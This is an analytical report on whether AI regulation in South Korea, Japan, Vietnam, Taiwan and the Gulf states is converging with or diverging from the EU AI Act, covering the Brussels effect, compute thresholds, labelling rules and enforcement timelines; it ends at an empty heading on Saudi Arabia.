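# Is AI regulation in Asia and the Gulf converging or fragmenting?

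## Why the EU model was expected to spread, and what changed

Until late 2024, most governments in Asia and the Gulf, China's aside, regulated artificial intelligence (AI) through national strategies, ethical principles and older laws on data and consumer protection. Since then, South Korea, Japan and Vietnam have passed laws specifically on AI, and the Gulf states (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) have been developing their own rules and guidance. All of them had the AI Act of the European Union (EU) in view as a model. The EU proposed the act in April 2021, and over the next two years many observers expected other states to copy it, much as they had copied EU law on data protection. Are these states' rules now converging, or are they fragmenting, so that a company must meet different duties in each market?

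States can converge in the subjects they regulate, the legal techniques they use or the legal force of their rules. Suppose two states respond to employers screening job applicants with AI. The first passes a statute that requires makers of such tools to test them for bias and keep records, and fines those that don't. The second publishes a guideline that recommends the same tests and records. The two have converged in subject matter, since both now have rules on AI in hiring, and in legal technique, since both single out a risky use and attach tests and records to it. But they are far apart in legal force. The first has binding law, which creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce, while the second has soft law, which creates no such duties by itself. The same two states therefore appear to be converging if we count the topics they regulate, and fragmenting if we count enforceable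 duties. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found this split in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, and wrote that states "converge on form, but diverge on force".

In 2020 almost no state had a binding law on AI as such. The first state in a region to copy the EU therefore makes the region's laws less uniform, and only later copies make them more uniform.

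### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is a horizontal law, meaning it covers AI in all sectors, and it binds foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. The European Commission's guide *Scope and objectives* sets out the Act's tiers. The strictest tier bans a few practices, such as social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images and emotion recognition at work. The next tier covers high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and the safety components of products such as medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep documentation and provide for human oversight. Before sale, each system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. Chatbots and AI-generated content are subject to disclosure rules, and most other AI faces no new requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do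 many kinds of task and serve as the basis for other products. Their makers must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its maker must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches.

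### The Brussels effect

The expectation that this law would spread was based on the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules abroad through the pull of the EU market and its reputation, without a treaty. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, describes two routes. On the de facto route, companies apply the EU standard worldwide because one product that meets it can be sold anywhere, as Apple and Google did with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. On the de jure route, other states write the EU standard into their own law, as Brazil did with much of the GDPR in 2020. An article in Privacy Laws & Business, *EU AI Act*, counts the direct reach of EU law over foreign companies as a further effect, but this is best treated separately because it requires no change in any other country's law.

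According to Crum, Bradford's theory predicts that an EU rule will spread only if several conditions hold. The market must be large enough that companies will not give it up. The regulator must have the capacity to make and enforce rules, and the inclination to make strict ones, since a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the laxer ones as well. The target must be inelastic, meaning that producers cannot easily move the regulated activity out of the regulator's reach. Production must also be non-divisible, meaning that running a separate version for the EU costs more than applying the EU standard everywhere. The theory can be tested because any of these conditions can fail.

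The conditions mostly concern companies. The theory expects legislatures to copy EU law because of the EU's reputation and, in data protection, because a state that matched the GDPR could secure the free flow of data from the EU. The EU approved such flows to Japan in 2019 and to South Korea in 2021. The AI Act offers no comparable benefit, so an Asian parliament that copies it gets a tested text at best, and no easier access to the European market.

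The forecasts were more cautious than the slogan. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought a de facto effect was likely for parts of the Act. They generally did not expect one from the bans, because a ban takes a product off the EU market but gives its maker no reason to withdraw it elsewhere. They expected the design of the conformity assessments to have the greatest influence, since it might become the gold standard for regulators elsewhere. Alex Engler, also writing in 2022, expected a global impact but, Crum reports, thought companies would differ greatly in their ability to avoid the requirements or separate their European business from the rest. In a 2023 book, Bradford wrote that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". She finished the book before the EU had settled the Act's final text, and Crum points out that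 it never mentions ChatGPT or any other large language model.

Others doubted the comparison with data protection. Almada, in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, expects the Act to have some influence, though perhaps less than the GDPR, and names two obstacles: the Act relies on institutions that only the EU has, and it reflects political compromises particular to Europe. Crum prefers a different theory, "experimentalist governance", in which regulators facing the same uncertainty watch one another and selectively copy what seems to work. Under that theory, rules would become partly alike, with borrowing in several directions. EU officials were less cautious than the academics. When the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, approved the Act in May 2024, it said the law could set a global standard, and its *Artificial intelligence act* page still draws the parallel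 with the GDPR.

### Can companies split the market?

Non-divisibility has caused the most argument, because data protection met that condition so clearly. Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, argued in April 2026 that AI does not meet the condition. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt their data pipelines, consent systems and storage, so running a second, laxer system for other countries would only have added cost. An AI company, by contrast, can train one model at great expense and sell it everywhere, while giving European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and everyone else the minimum. Christoph allowed an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, where EU rules may eventually force changes to the model itself. Those rules could then shape practice elsewhere if the EU specifies them early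 enough.

Six months earlier, M. V. Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program, had argued the opposite about the same class of models. Her evidence was the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. She argued that the Code's safety measures apply to the model as a whole rather than to the products others build from it. Because customising a model for each market is costly, she reasoned, a company that signs the Code will in practice follow it everywhere.

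The two agree that a company cannot cheaply confine a change in the model to Europe, but they differ over how far EU rules force such changes. The Code partly supports each argument. *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, a February essay (Christoph, 2026), lists the Code's commitments for makers of the largest models: a safety framework, evaluations before release, model reports, and incident reports by a deadline. A company can file a report in Brussels and nowhere else, but if an evaluation turns up a dangerous ability and the company trains it away, customers in Seoul and Riyadh get the altered model too. However, Iradukunda's argument applies only to companies that signed the Code, and The Decoder reported that Meta did not.

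Christoph's argument is the stronger one for most of what Asian and Gulf governments regulate. A credit-scoring tool that a bank in Hanoi builds from Vietnamese loan records never enters the EU market. A hiring tool sold in both Europe and Asia is a mixed case, because the Act's requirements on data and human oversight affect its design, while much of the rest is documentation. Christoph's February essay also describes a weaker mechanism that could still work. If companies find it cheaper to reuse their EU evaluations and paperwork than to prepare a new set for each country, the EU format will spread without any legislature adopting it. Many governments in Asia and the Gulf have industrial ambitions in AI, however, and he adds that such countries may prefer their own assurance systems, even at a higher cost, because they want to build local expertise.

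### The United States: fewer federal rules, more state laws

While this argument went on, the two largest Western regulators changed course. The United States had never had a horizontal AI statute, but an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models, among other things, to share safety-test results with the federal government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed an order that made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. His administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The Decoder contrasted the plan's focus on cutting regulation and oversight with the AI Act, which the EU intended as a global example of putting fundamental rights first.

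*Patchwork vs Framework* (Bowen and Lölfing, 2026) describes American AI law as a fragmented system in which companies must comply with many different state laws. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state statute aimed at developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Its subject matter is close to that of the EU's rules on systemic risk, but Schwab and colleagues note that its two central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in EU law.

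In December 2025 Trump signed another order, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. When Bowen and Lölfing wrote in August 2026, it was still unsettled whether federal policy would override those laws. An Asian government that wants to follow the American example therefore has at least two approaches to choose from, and California's looks rather closer to the EU's than the federal one does.

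### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's own change began on 19 November 2025 with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the AI part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The immediate cause was that the European standards bodies had missed an August 2025 deadline for the detailed technical standards companies were to rely on to meet the high-risk rules. The Commission therefore wanted to tie the high-risk duties to the arrival of standards or guidance. *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, explains that once the Commission confirmed that such support existed, the duties would apply six months later for the uses listed in the Act and twelve months later for AI in regulated products, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

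Parliament preferred the certainty of fixed dates and voted for them by 569 to 45 in March 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records a provisional deal on 7 May and the Council's final approval on 29 June. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that Parliament passed the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The new law adopted the latest dates possible under the Commission's proposal as the actual dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

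The dates below come from the Commission's guide to the original Act and from the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General application | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
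| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also changed the substance of the rules, loosening some and tightening others. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but they must take measures to support that understanding. Legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a function that only adds convenience or improves performance does not make a system high-risk. They moved machinery largely out of the Act and into its own sectoral law. They also banned AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and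 gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, power to impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover.

"Deregulation" therefore fits what happened to the high-risk rules better than what happened to the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's power to enforce the general-purpose rules began on 2 August 2026, the same date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* had given before the Omnibus. Two weeks earlier, the Commission had adopted rules of procedure for its own cases in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

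It is harder to settle why the EU gave way on the high-risk rules. The preamble to the amending law attributes the delay to late standards and unprepared national authorities. *Europe's regulatory double bind*, a commentary in World Commerce Review, doubts that this was the only cause. It cites a Reuters report that the delay followed pressure from large technology companies, and a statement by the US commerce secretary that linked tariff relief to changes in digital regulation. It adds that the pressure had support inside the EU. This evidence shows that the pressure was real but not that it was decisive, since the missing standards alone would have made the August 2026 deadline hard to meet.

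Two of Bradford's conditions, regulatory capacity and a preference for strict rules, look weaker for high-risk AI than they did in 2022. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the Act's conformity assessments to have the most influence, but these will not become compulsory before December 2027. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, so Korean regulators will have had almost two years of practice with "high-impact" AI, roughly the same category, before the EU applies its own high-risk duties.

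## What the new Asian laws require, and when each was passed

South Korea, Japan, Vietnam and Taiwan have all passed AI laws that apply across sectors since December 2024. All four laws commit the state to promoting AI, but only the Korean and Vietnamese ones give companies duties that an authority can enforce. In the table below, the Vietnamese entries follow the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Korean entries rest mainly on *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, and the Japanese ones on the same organisation's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. The main source for the duties in Taiwan's law is Li and Hsiung's *AI Watch*.

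| | South Korea | Japan | Vietnam | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 26 December 2024 | 28 May 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 23 December 2025 |
| In force | 22 January 2026 | Mostly 4 June 2025 | 1 March 2026 | 14 January 2026 |
| Promotion | Data centres, training data, help for small firms | National AI plan, shared computing, research, skills | National fund, computing vouchers, tax and procurement preferences | Research, industry, retraining |
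| Risk categories | High-impact AI; very large models | None | High, medium and low risk; some bans | Left to a ministry framework |
| Duties on companies | Risk plan, explanation, human oversight, records | "Endeavor to cooperate" with the government | Risk management, data quality, human oversight, conformity assessment | None |
| Labelling of AI output | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Local representative | Large foreign firms | No | Foreign providers of high-risk AI need a contact point, and some a representative | No |
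| Penalties | Up to 30 million won (about $21,000) | None | Fines left to government decree | None |
| Transition | One year before entry into force, then a grace period on fines | None | 12 months for existing systems, 18 in health, education and finance | Government has two years to revise other laws |

Sources give different dates for Taiwan's AI Basic Act because some count from the vote. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists it as enacted on 23 December 2025, the day the legislature passed it. *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, and *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force*, by the Taiwanese lawyers Tseng and Cheng, both say the act was promulgated and took effect on 14 January 2026.

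### South Korea: EU-style duties with a narrow reach

The Korean act combines industrial policy with regulation. The Ministry of Science and ICT must fund projects that produce training data, and the government may help pay for data centres. A company must check before release whether its product is high-impact AI, and it can ask the ministry if it is unsure. If the product is high-impact, the company must run a risk management plan, explain results as far as the technology allows, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records.

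The act's legal approach is close to the EU's treatment of high-risk AI, but it has no bans or compulsory conformity assessment. Companies need only "endeavor" to assess the effect of a high-impact system on basic rights. They have a commercial reason to do so, because the act requires government agencies to give priority to assessed products when buying.

South Korea's duties for high-impact AI apply to very few products so far. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the government counts only fully automated systems in critical sectors as high-impact, and that no domestic service met this test when the law took effect. Self-driving cars that need no human driver in normal use might meet it later. The EU lists credit scoring as high-risk, so a company that supplies a bank with a model for scoring loan applicants will face the full set of duties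 there from December 2027. On the Korean government's reading, the same model is not high-impact if a loan officer makes the final decision. Korea's head start over the EU in supervising such systems is therefore smaller than the dates suggest.

Korea's fines are also low. The EU's ceiling for breaching the high-risk rules, €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, is more than 700 times Korea's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ministry can fine a company for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a required representative, or disobeying a corrective order. The ministry would first order a company with no risk management plan to write one, and could fine it only if it ignored the order.

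The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. An industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google had asked it to suspend enforcement for at least six months, and preferably a year, in comments on the draft enforcement decree (CCIA, 2025). The association said companies would not see the final decree and some 400 pages of guidelines until weeks before the law took effect.

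Much of the practical content is in those lower-ranking texts. The law firm Baker Botts describes a hierarchy from the act through the decree and ministerial notices to non-binding guidelines meant to shape how companies comply. The decree took effect on the same day as the act, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The decree also had to specify which foreign companies need a Korean representative. Under the draft that Mondaq summarised, a company would need one if it met any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily Korean users over three months.

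In articles for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Eichen and Min interpret South Korea's AI Act differently. Eichen writes that it follows the example of the EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, notes that many people abroad had expected an EU-style framework but found that the draft decree was different. Both can be right, since Eichen is describing how the act regulates and Min's title is about how strictly it does so.

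### Japan and Taiwan: laws addressed to the state

Japan's act requires companies only to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. Japanese statutes often contain such reasonable-efforts duties, which are unenforceable. The act instead organises the government's work on AI. An AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of all ministers and chaired by the prime minister, draws up a national plan. Officials collect information, study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and advise the companies involved.

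The pressure on companies comes from publicity. The Future of Privacy Forum cites Japanese news reports that the government could probably name companies in serious cases, and thinks this might deter them because Japanese businesses value their reputation highly. That is plausible, but it is a prediction based on business culture, not on evidence from cases. The government said it was worried about Japan having too little AI, and its summary of the act cited a Stanford ranking that put the country twelfth in the world for private AI investment.

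Taiwan's act has only 20 clauses and, as Li and Hsiung read it, places no obligations on the private sector. It mainly requires officials to review existing laws and fill any gaps within two years of January 2026, according to Law.asia's *AI Basic Act*. The Ministry of Digital Affairs has issued the first version of a risk classification framework, and in May the cabinet announced a committee to oversee AI policy, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Sectoral laws could still impose binding duties by early 2028, so Taiwan's position is less settled than Japan's.

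Taiwan was watching Korea while it drafted its law. *Lessons from South Korea as Taiwan prepares AI basic law*, by Chiang and Chan, described disputes in Korea over the act's definitions and which companies it covered, and reported industry observers' advice to avoid excessive obligations. Taiwan's final text is consistent with that advice, though this does not prove that legislators followed it.

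### Vietnam: the closest to the EU

Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes many of the Vietnamese law's concepts as lifted from the EU's AI Act. The law's requirements for high-risk systems support this description. Providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical files and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Each system also needs a conformity assessment before use, which an outside body must perform for systems on a special list and the provider may perform for others. Like the EU, Vietnam bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, but it has no specific ban on social scoring or on emotion recognition at work.

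Vietnam appears to have borrowed its definition of AI from Korea. It defines AI as the electronic execution of human abilities, including "learning, reasoning, perception, judgment, and natural language understanding". Korea's act, passed a year earlier, lists the same five abilities in the same order. Vietnam's next definition, of an AI *system*, follows the wording of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the EU also drew on. *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the state news agency's VietnamPlus, said that the safeguards drew on the EU and Korea and that the support for industry resembled Japan's. This mix of sources fits Crum's experimentalism better than a simple Brussels effect.

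Vietnam's law goes further than the EU's AI Act in some places. A provider must notify the science ministry before launching a medium-risk system, which includes AI that people could mistake for a human. In the EU, the maker of an ordinary chatbot need only ensure that users know they are talking to a machine. If a high-risk system causes harm in Vietnam even though everyone followed the rules, the organisation using it must compensate the victim and may then seek repayment from the supplier. The AI Act has no such rule. Vietnam also requires important applications in essential sectors, on a list set by the prime minister, to run on national AI infrastructure. A company can't meet that requirement with documents prepared for EU compliance, so the two markets are fragmenting on this point.

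In other respects, Vietnam's AI law does not go as far as the EU model. A 2025 draft had four risk tiers and special duties for powerful general-purpose models, according to Digital Watch's *Vietnam unveils draft AI law inspired by EU model*. The law firm Baker McKenzie found that the draft also allowed fines based on a company's global revenue. The final law has three tiers and no duties specific to general-purpose models, and it leaves the amounts of fines to the government. A decree reported in Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) caps fines for organisations at 200 million dong, but it covers the digital technology industry, which has its own law, and does not set fines under the AI law.

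Vietnam's law devotes seven articles to risk management but ten to infrastructure, data, funding, training and other support.

#### Putting the law into practice

Vietnam's law took effect before the government had finished the rules needed to apply it, and the first implementing decree followed two months later, on 1 May 2026. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), the decree exempts many office tools and internal systems from the higher tiers, and gives companies 72 hours to report urgent incidents and five working days to report other serious ones. The decree also recognises equivalent international technical documentation. This makes it easier for the EU format to spread through companies reusing their files, which is the weaker mechanism that Christoph described. In early June, the online portal for notifications had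 still not opened.

Vietnam's prime minister issued the list of high-risk systems on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister issued Decision promulgating List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and it took effect on 15 August. The list names 46 systems, by Morrison Foerster's count, and covers six sectors, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026).

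Systems already in operation on 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. The authorities can still stop a system during this period if it threatens serious harm. New systems get no grace period, so a diagnostic tool that a hospital adopted in April 2026 fell under the law at once, four months before the high-risk list applied.

On 27 February, two days before Vietnam's law took effect, the association that had lobbied Korea asked Vietnam for an 18-month moratorium (Kashyap, 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*). The law still took effect on schedule. The companies' complaint about timing was reasonable because the list and portal were missing, whether or not 18 months was the right length for a delay.

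### One model under two thresholds

For very large models, Korea and the EU use the same technique with different numbers. Engineers commonly estimate the operations needed to train a model as six times its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. For a model with 420 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (4.2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

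That is five times the EU threshold of 10²⁵, so the EU presumes the model poses a systemic risk. Its maker must notify the Commission and, unless it rebuts the presumption, meet the extra duties for such models.

In Korea, the safety duties for large models start at 10²⁶ training operations. The same model has half that number, so its maker does not have to give the Korean ministry a risk assessment or safety report, but must still label what the model generates. Baker Botts notes that risk-based criteria apply in addition to the numerical threshold. The system must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must be capable of affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights widely and seriously. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would pass the numerical test in both places, but in Korea the safety duties would apply only if it also met these two conditions.

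Korea borrowed the idea of a compute threshold, which the EU also uses, but took the number from the United States. The Korean ministry referred to the American standard when it chose 10²⁶, the figure in President Biden's revoked order and now in California's law. The gap between the Korean and EU thresholds matters less to companies than to Korean regulators. The maker of our model can meet both sets of rules by meeting the EU's, but Korean regulators have no right to a safety report on a model that their European counterparts supervise.

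### Labelling is where the rules are most alike

The most common requirement in these laws is to label AI-generated content. Labelling is mandatory in China, Korea, India and Vietnam, and all four introduced their current rules within six months of one another.

| | In force | Visible notice or label | Machine-readable mark | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | AI services and platforms |
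| South Korea | January 2026 | Yes, and clear to users if the content looks real | Not compulsory | Companies offering generative AI |
| India | February 2026 | Yes | Yes, where technically feasible | Online platforms and tools |
| Vietnam | March 2026 | Yes, if the content could mislead | Yes, for audio, images and video | Providers mark, deployers label |

China's labelling measures require both a label that people can see or hear and data hidden in the file, and platforms must check uploads for that data. Under India's amended rules for online intermediaries, tools that create synthetic audio or images must label them, and large social media platforms must ask users to declare such content and then check the declaration. In Vietnam, as in the EU, the provider must build in a machine-readable mark, and whoever publishes a deepfake must label it. Korea, Vietnam and the EU all relax the rules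 on the label's form for artistic works. A later Vietnamese decree, described in Đại Đoàn Kết's *Tác phẩm báo chí sử dụng AI phải gắn nhãn* (2026), requires news organisations to label text, images, sound and video that they create or edit with AI.

These rules have converged in subject matter, largely in technique, and to some extent in legal force, since each creates a duty rather than a recommendation. They also come close to meeting Bradford's condition of non-divisibility, because a company cannot know where a video will travel after a user downloads it, so marking every file is simpler than marking some. The main obstacle is technical detail, since companies will need several marks in the same file if each state prescribes its own label size or metadata format. Vietnam's decree allows different methods, including metadata and digital signatures, whereas China has a compulsory national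 standard.

The EU's influence explains only some of these similarities. China has required labels on some synthetic content since January 2023, before the EU had agreed the AI Act, and all four Asian regimes were in force before the EU's labelling duties began to apply in August 2026. Vietnam's wording closely follows the EU's, but a shared concern about deepfakes would explain much of the similarity in the other three regimes, even if they copied nothing.

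### Did Washington and Brussels cause the lighter laws?

Korea's parliament passed its AI law on 26 December 2024, almost four weeks before President Trump revoked the Biden order and almost eleven months before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. This timing is evidence against the idea that Asian governments chose promotion-first laws because they saw the United States deregulate and the EU retreat, and lowered their own ambitions. Korean legislators might have anticipated Trump's policy after his election in November, but the first Korean bill dates from 2021, and its title already paired fostering AI with building trust.

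Japan passed its act in May 2025, after Trump's order, so American influence is possible, but the Omnibus cannot have shaped the act. Earlier domestic policy could also explain it. Japan had relied on voluntary guidelines for years, and in 2024 a government white paper set the goal of becoming the world's "most AI-friendly country".

Vietnam fits the theory poorly. Its National Assembly voted three weeks after the Omnibus proposal, when copying the EU's high-risk rules had become less popular, but it still copied much of them. Taiwan adopted a far lighter law two weeks after Vietnam's vote, so the two governments made different choices despite facing the same news from Washington and Brussels. Taiwan's choice also had earlier origins. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act including design requirement enters into force* dates the law's public consultation to July 2024.

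The Korean and Japanese statutes passed before the Omnibus, so it cannot have caused them, and the Korean statute also passed before Trump's orders. The dates are much weaker evidence about what happened after the votes or between drafts. Vietnam dropped its revenue-based fines and its duties for general-purpose models during 2025, after American policy had changed. The reason could be foreign example, lobbying or doubts about Vietnam's capacity to enforce these rules, and the dates alone don't show which.

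Enforcement is even more open to outside influence, because a ministry can relax it without another vote. Korean officials, for example, have said they may extend the country's grace period depending on international standards and market conditions. The promised minimum of one year ends in January 2027, almost a year before the EU's high-risk duties take effect.

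## What the Gulf states have adopted

No Gulf state appears to have a binding AI law in force that applies across sectors. Bahrain has come closest, with a bill that its upper house backed in 2024, and Saudi Arabia has drafted a policy with EU-style risk tiers. Companies in the Gulf still face enforceable duties when they use AI, but these come from data protection laws, financial regulators and free zones with their own legal systems.

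| | Binding rules that cover some AI | Policies and guidance | Drafts and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Data protection law (2018) | National AI policy (2025), Gulf ethics manual | AI bill of 38 articles |
| Kuwait and Oman | No horizontal AI law known | National strategies, Gulf ethics manual | None known |
| Qatar | Data protection law (2016), central bank rules on AI in finance (2024) | Security guidelines for AI (2024) | Motion on an AI law, in committee |
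| Saudi Arabia | Data protection law (2021) | Ethics principles (2023), generative AI guidelines (2024), risk management framework (2026) | Global AI Hub Law (2025), Responsible AI Policy (2026, final status unclear) |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Federal data protection law (2021), AI rules in a Dubai free zone (2023) | Ethics principles (2022), AI charter (2024), central bank guidance note (2026) | None known |

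The evidence is thinnest for Kuwait and Oman. Like the other four states, they belong to the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), whose ministerial committee for e-government issued the ethics manual. In *Bahrain launches National AI Policy and adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025), the country's Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA) announced Bahrain's adoption of the manual. The manual calls for AI that respects human dignity, Islamic values and the cultural identity of Gulf societies. Although it is only guidance, it is the closest the Gulf states have to a common text on AI.

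### Bahrain and Qatar: proposals, not laws

Bahrain has an AI bill but no AI law, though some accounts credit it with one. Al-Khalifa, in *FALQs*, a December 2024 guide from the US Law Library of Congress, wrote that Bahrain was "enacting the region's first comprehensive AI law". The claim stems from a vote on 28 April 2024 in the Shura Council, the upper house of parliament, on a proposal from five of its members. GDN Online reported that the government would then draft the proposal as legislation and refer it to parliament. In November 2025 the government's iGA, in *UNESCO’s Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Methodology Report* (2025), described the bill as "currently under parliamentary review". Dalal Al Zayed, who chairs the Shura Council's legal committee, still called it a draft in July 2026, in Al Bilad's *الزايد لـ “البلاد”: سحب الترخيص أبرز عقوبات إساءة استخدام الذكاء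 الاصطناعي* (2026).

The bill, as the Shura Council approved it, is stricter than the EU's AI Act in one important respect, because it would require anyone who programs, develops or sells an AI system to get a licence from a new AI unit. The EU doesn't license AI developers. The bill would also forbid decisions about human life or liberty based on AI alone, and its penalties include up to three years in prison and fines of up to 20,000 dinars (about $53,000).

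Bahrain's government objected to much of this in a letter to parliament. According to Darwish's *AI Regulation Bill Faces Pushback as Bahrain Eyes Practical Alternatives*, the government argued that existing laws on data, cybercrime and civil liability already covered most of the same issues, and that a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under supervision, would work better. It also pointed out that the bill covered only entities based in Bahrain, so foreign companies serving Bahrainis from abroad would be exempt. Al Zayed has told GDN Online that the planned law draws on the European framework and an Arab model law, so the final text may look more European than the 2024 proposal did.

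On AI, Qatar's Shura Council has sent only a motion to committee. Middle East AI News' *Qatar's Shura Council mulls next steps for future AI legislation* describes it as a motion to draft a law. The council's own news item, published on 27 April 2026, is easy to misread because its headline, "Debates AI Governance and Refers Draft Legislation to Committees", suggests that the draft legislation was about AI. The draft laws concerned voluntary work and the state audit office (Qatar Shura Council, 2026).

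The parliamentary record confirms that Qatar has no AI law covering all sectors, but the country has stricter rules for finance. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Middle East’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security* (2025), the Qatar Central Bank's 2024 AI guidelines are mandatory, and financial firms need the bank's approval before they use a high-risk system. The exact force of the guidelines is less certain, because this account of them comes from a law firm.

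### The UAE: guidance, free zones and licences

In 2017 the UAE launched its AI strategy and appointed the world's first minister for AI. Its 2022 ethics guidelines and its 2024 charter of twelve principles are non-binding. The federal laws that deal directly with new technology mostly remove legal barriers to it. A 2018 law, for example, lets the Cabinet grant an interim licence to an AI project that no existing legislation covers, and temporarily exempt the project from other federal laws.

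The stricter rules are in the free zones. In 2023, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a financial district with its own common-law system, added Regulation 10 to its data protection rules. Crowell & Moring calls it the Middle East's first regulation on autonomous AI systems. Because it is part of data protection law, it covers only AI that processes personal data. The data protection commissioners of the DIFC and Abu Dhabi's financial free zone have both issued decisions and imposed sanctions, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026).

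Outside the free zones, the 2021 federal data protection law applies. By June 2026, the government had still not issued the regulations needed to implement it, and no authority had a clear mandate to supervise private companies. A company can therefore face fragmented rules within one city. If a wealth manager uses the same AI tool to assess clients at an office in the DIFC and at another elsewhere in Dubai, the DIFC office must deal with a specific AI regulation and an active regulator, while the other falls under the federal law.

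#### The new federal authority

On 14 June 2026 the UAE announced a federal authority for AI and data, which could narrow this gap. It combines the government's AI office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator and the UAE Data Office, which never became fully operational. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, chairs the authority, which reports to the Cabinet. It will propose policies and legislation, set standards for managing AI and data, and run government data platforms.

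The UAE authority's announced powers over companies are much less clear. Global Government Forum's *UAE creates dedicated artificial intelligence and data authority* (2026) says that the standards are meant to strengthen compliance across federal bodies, and mentions no power to license or fine private AI developers. Morgan Lewis reports that market participants expect the authority to finish the data protection regulations and begin enforcing the law. If it does, the UAE will have a working regulator for much of the AI that handles personal data, without having passed an AI act.

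#### How guidance can bind a bank

Guidance has more force when it comes from a body that also licenses the companies it addresses. The UAE central bank's 2026 guidance note on AI is soft law, but banks need the central bank's licence to operate, and its examiners can ask a bank why it ignored the note. A retailer using the same AI model has no such supervisor. The note's practical force depends on how examiners use it, but banks may well follow it before that becomes clear.

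Qatar's central bank uses the same relationship more openly, by requiring advance approval. The pattern is also common outside the Gulf. Schwab and colleagues found that where states impose duties related to general-purpose AI, the duties tend to fall on supervised firms, platforms and other users of AI, through institutions that already regulated them for other reasons.

### Saudi Arabia: foreign law inside the kingdom

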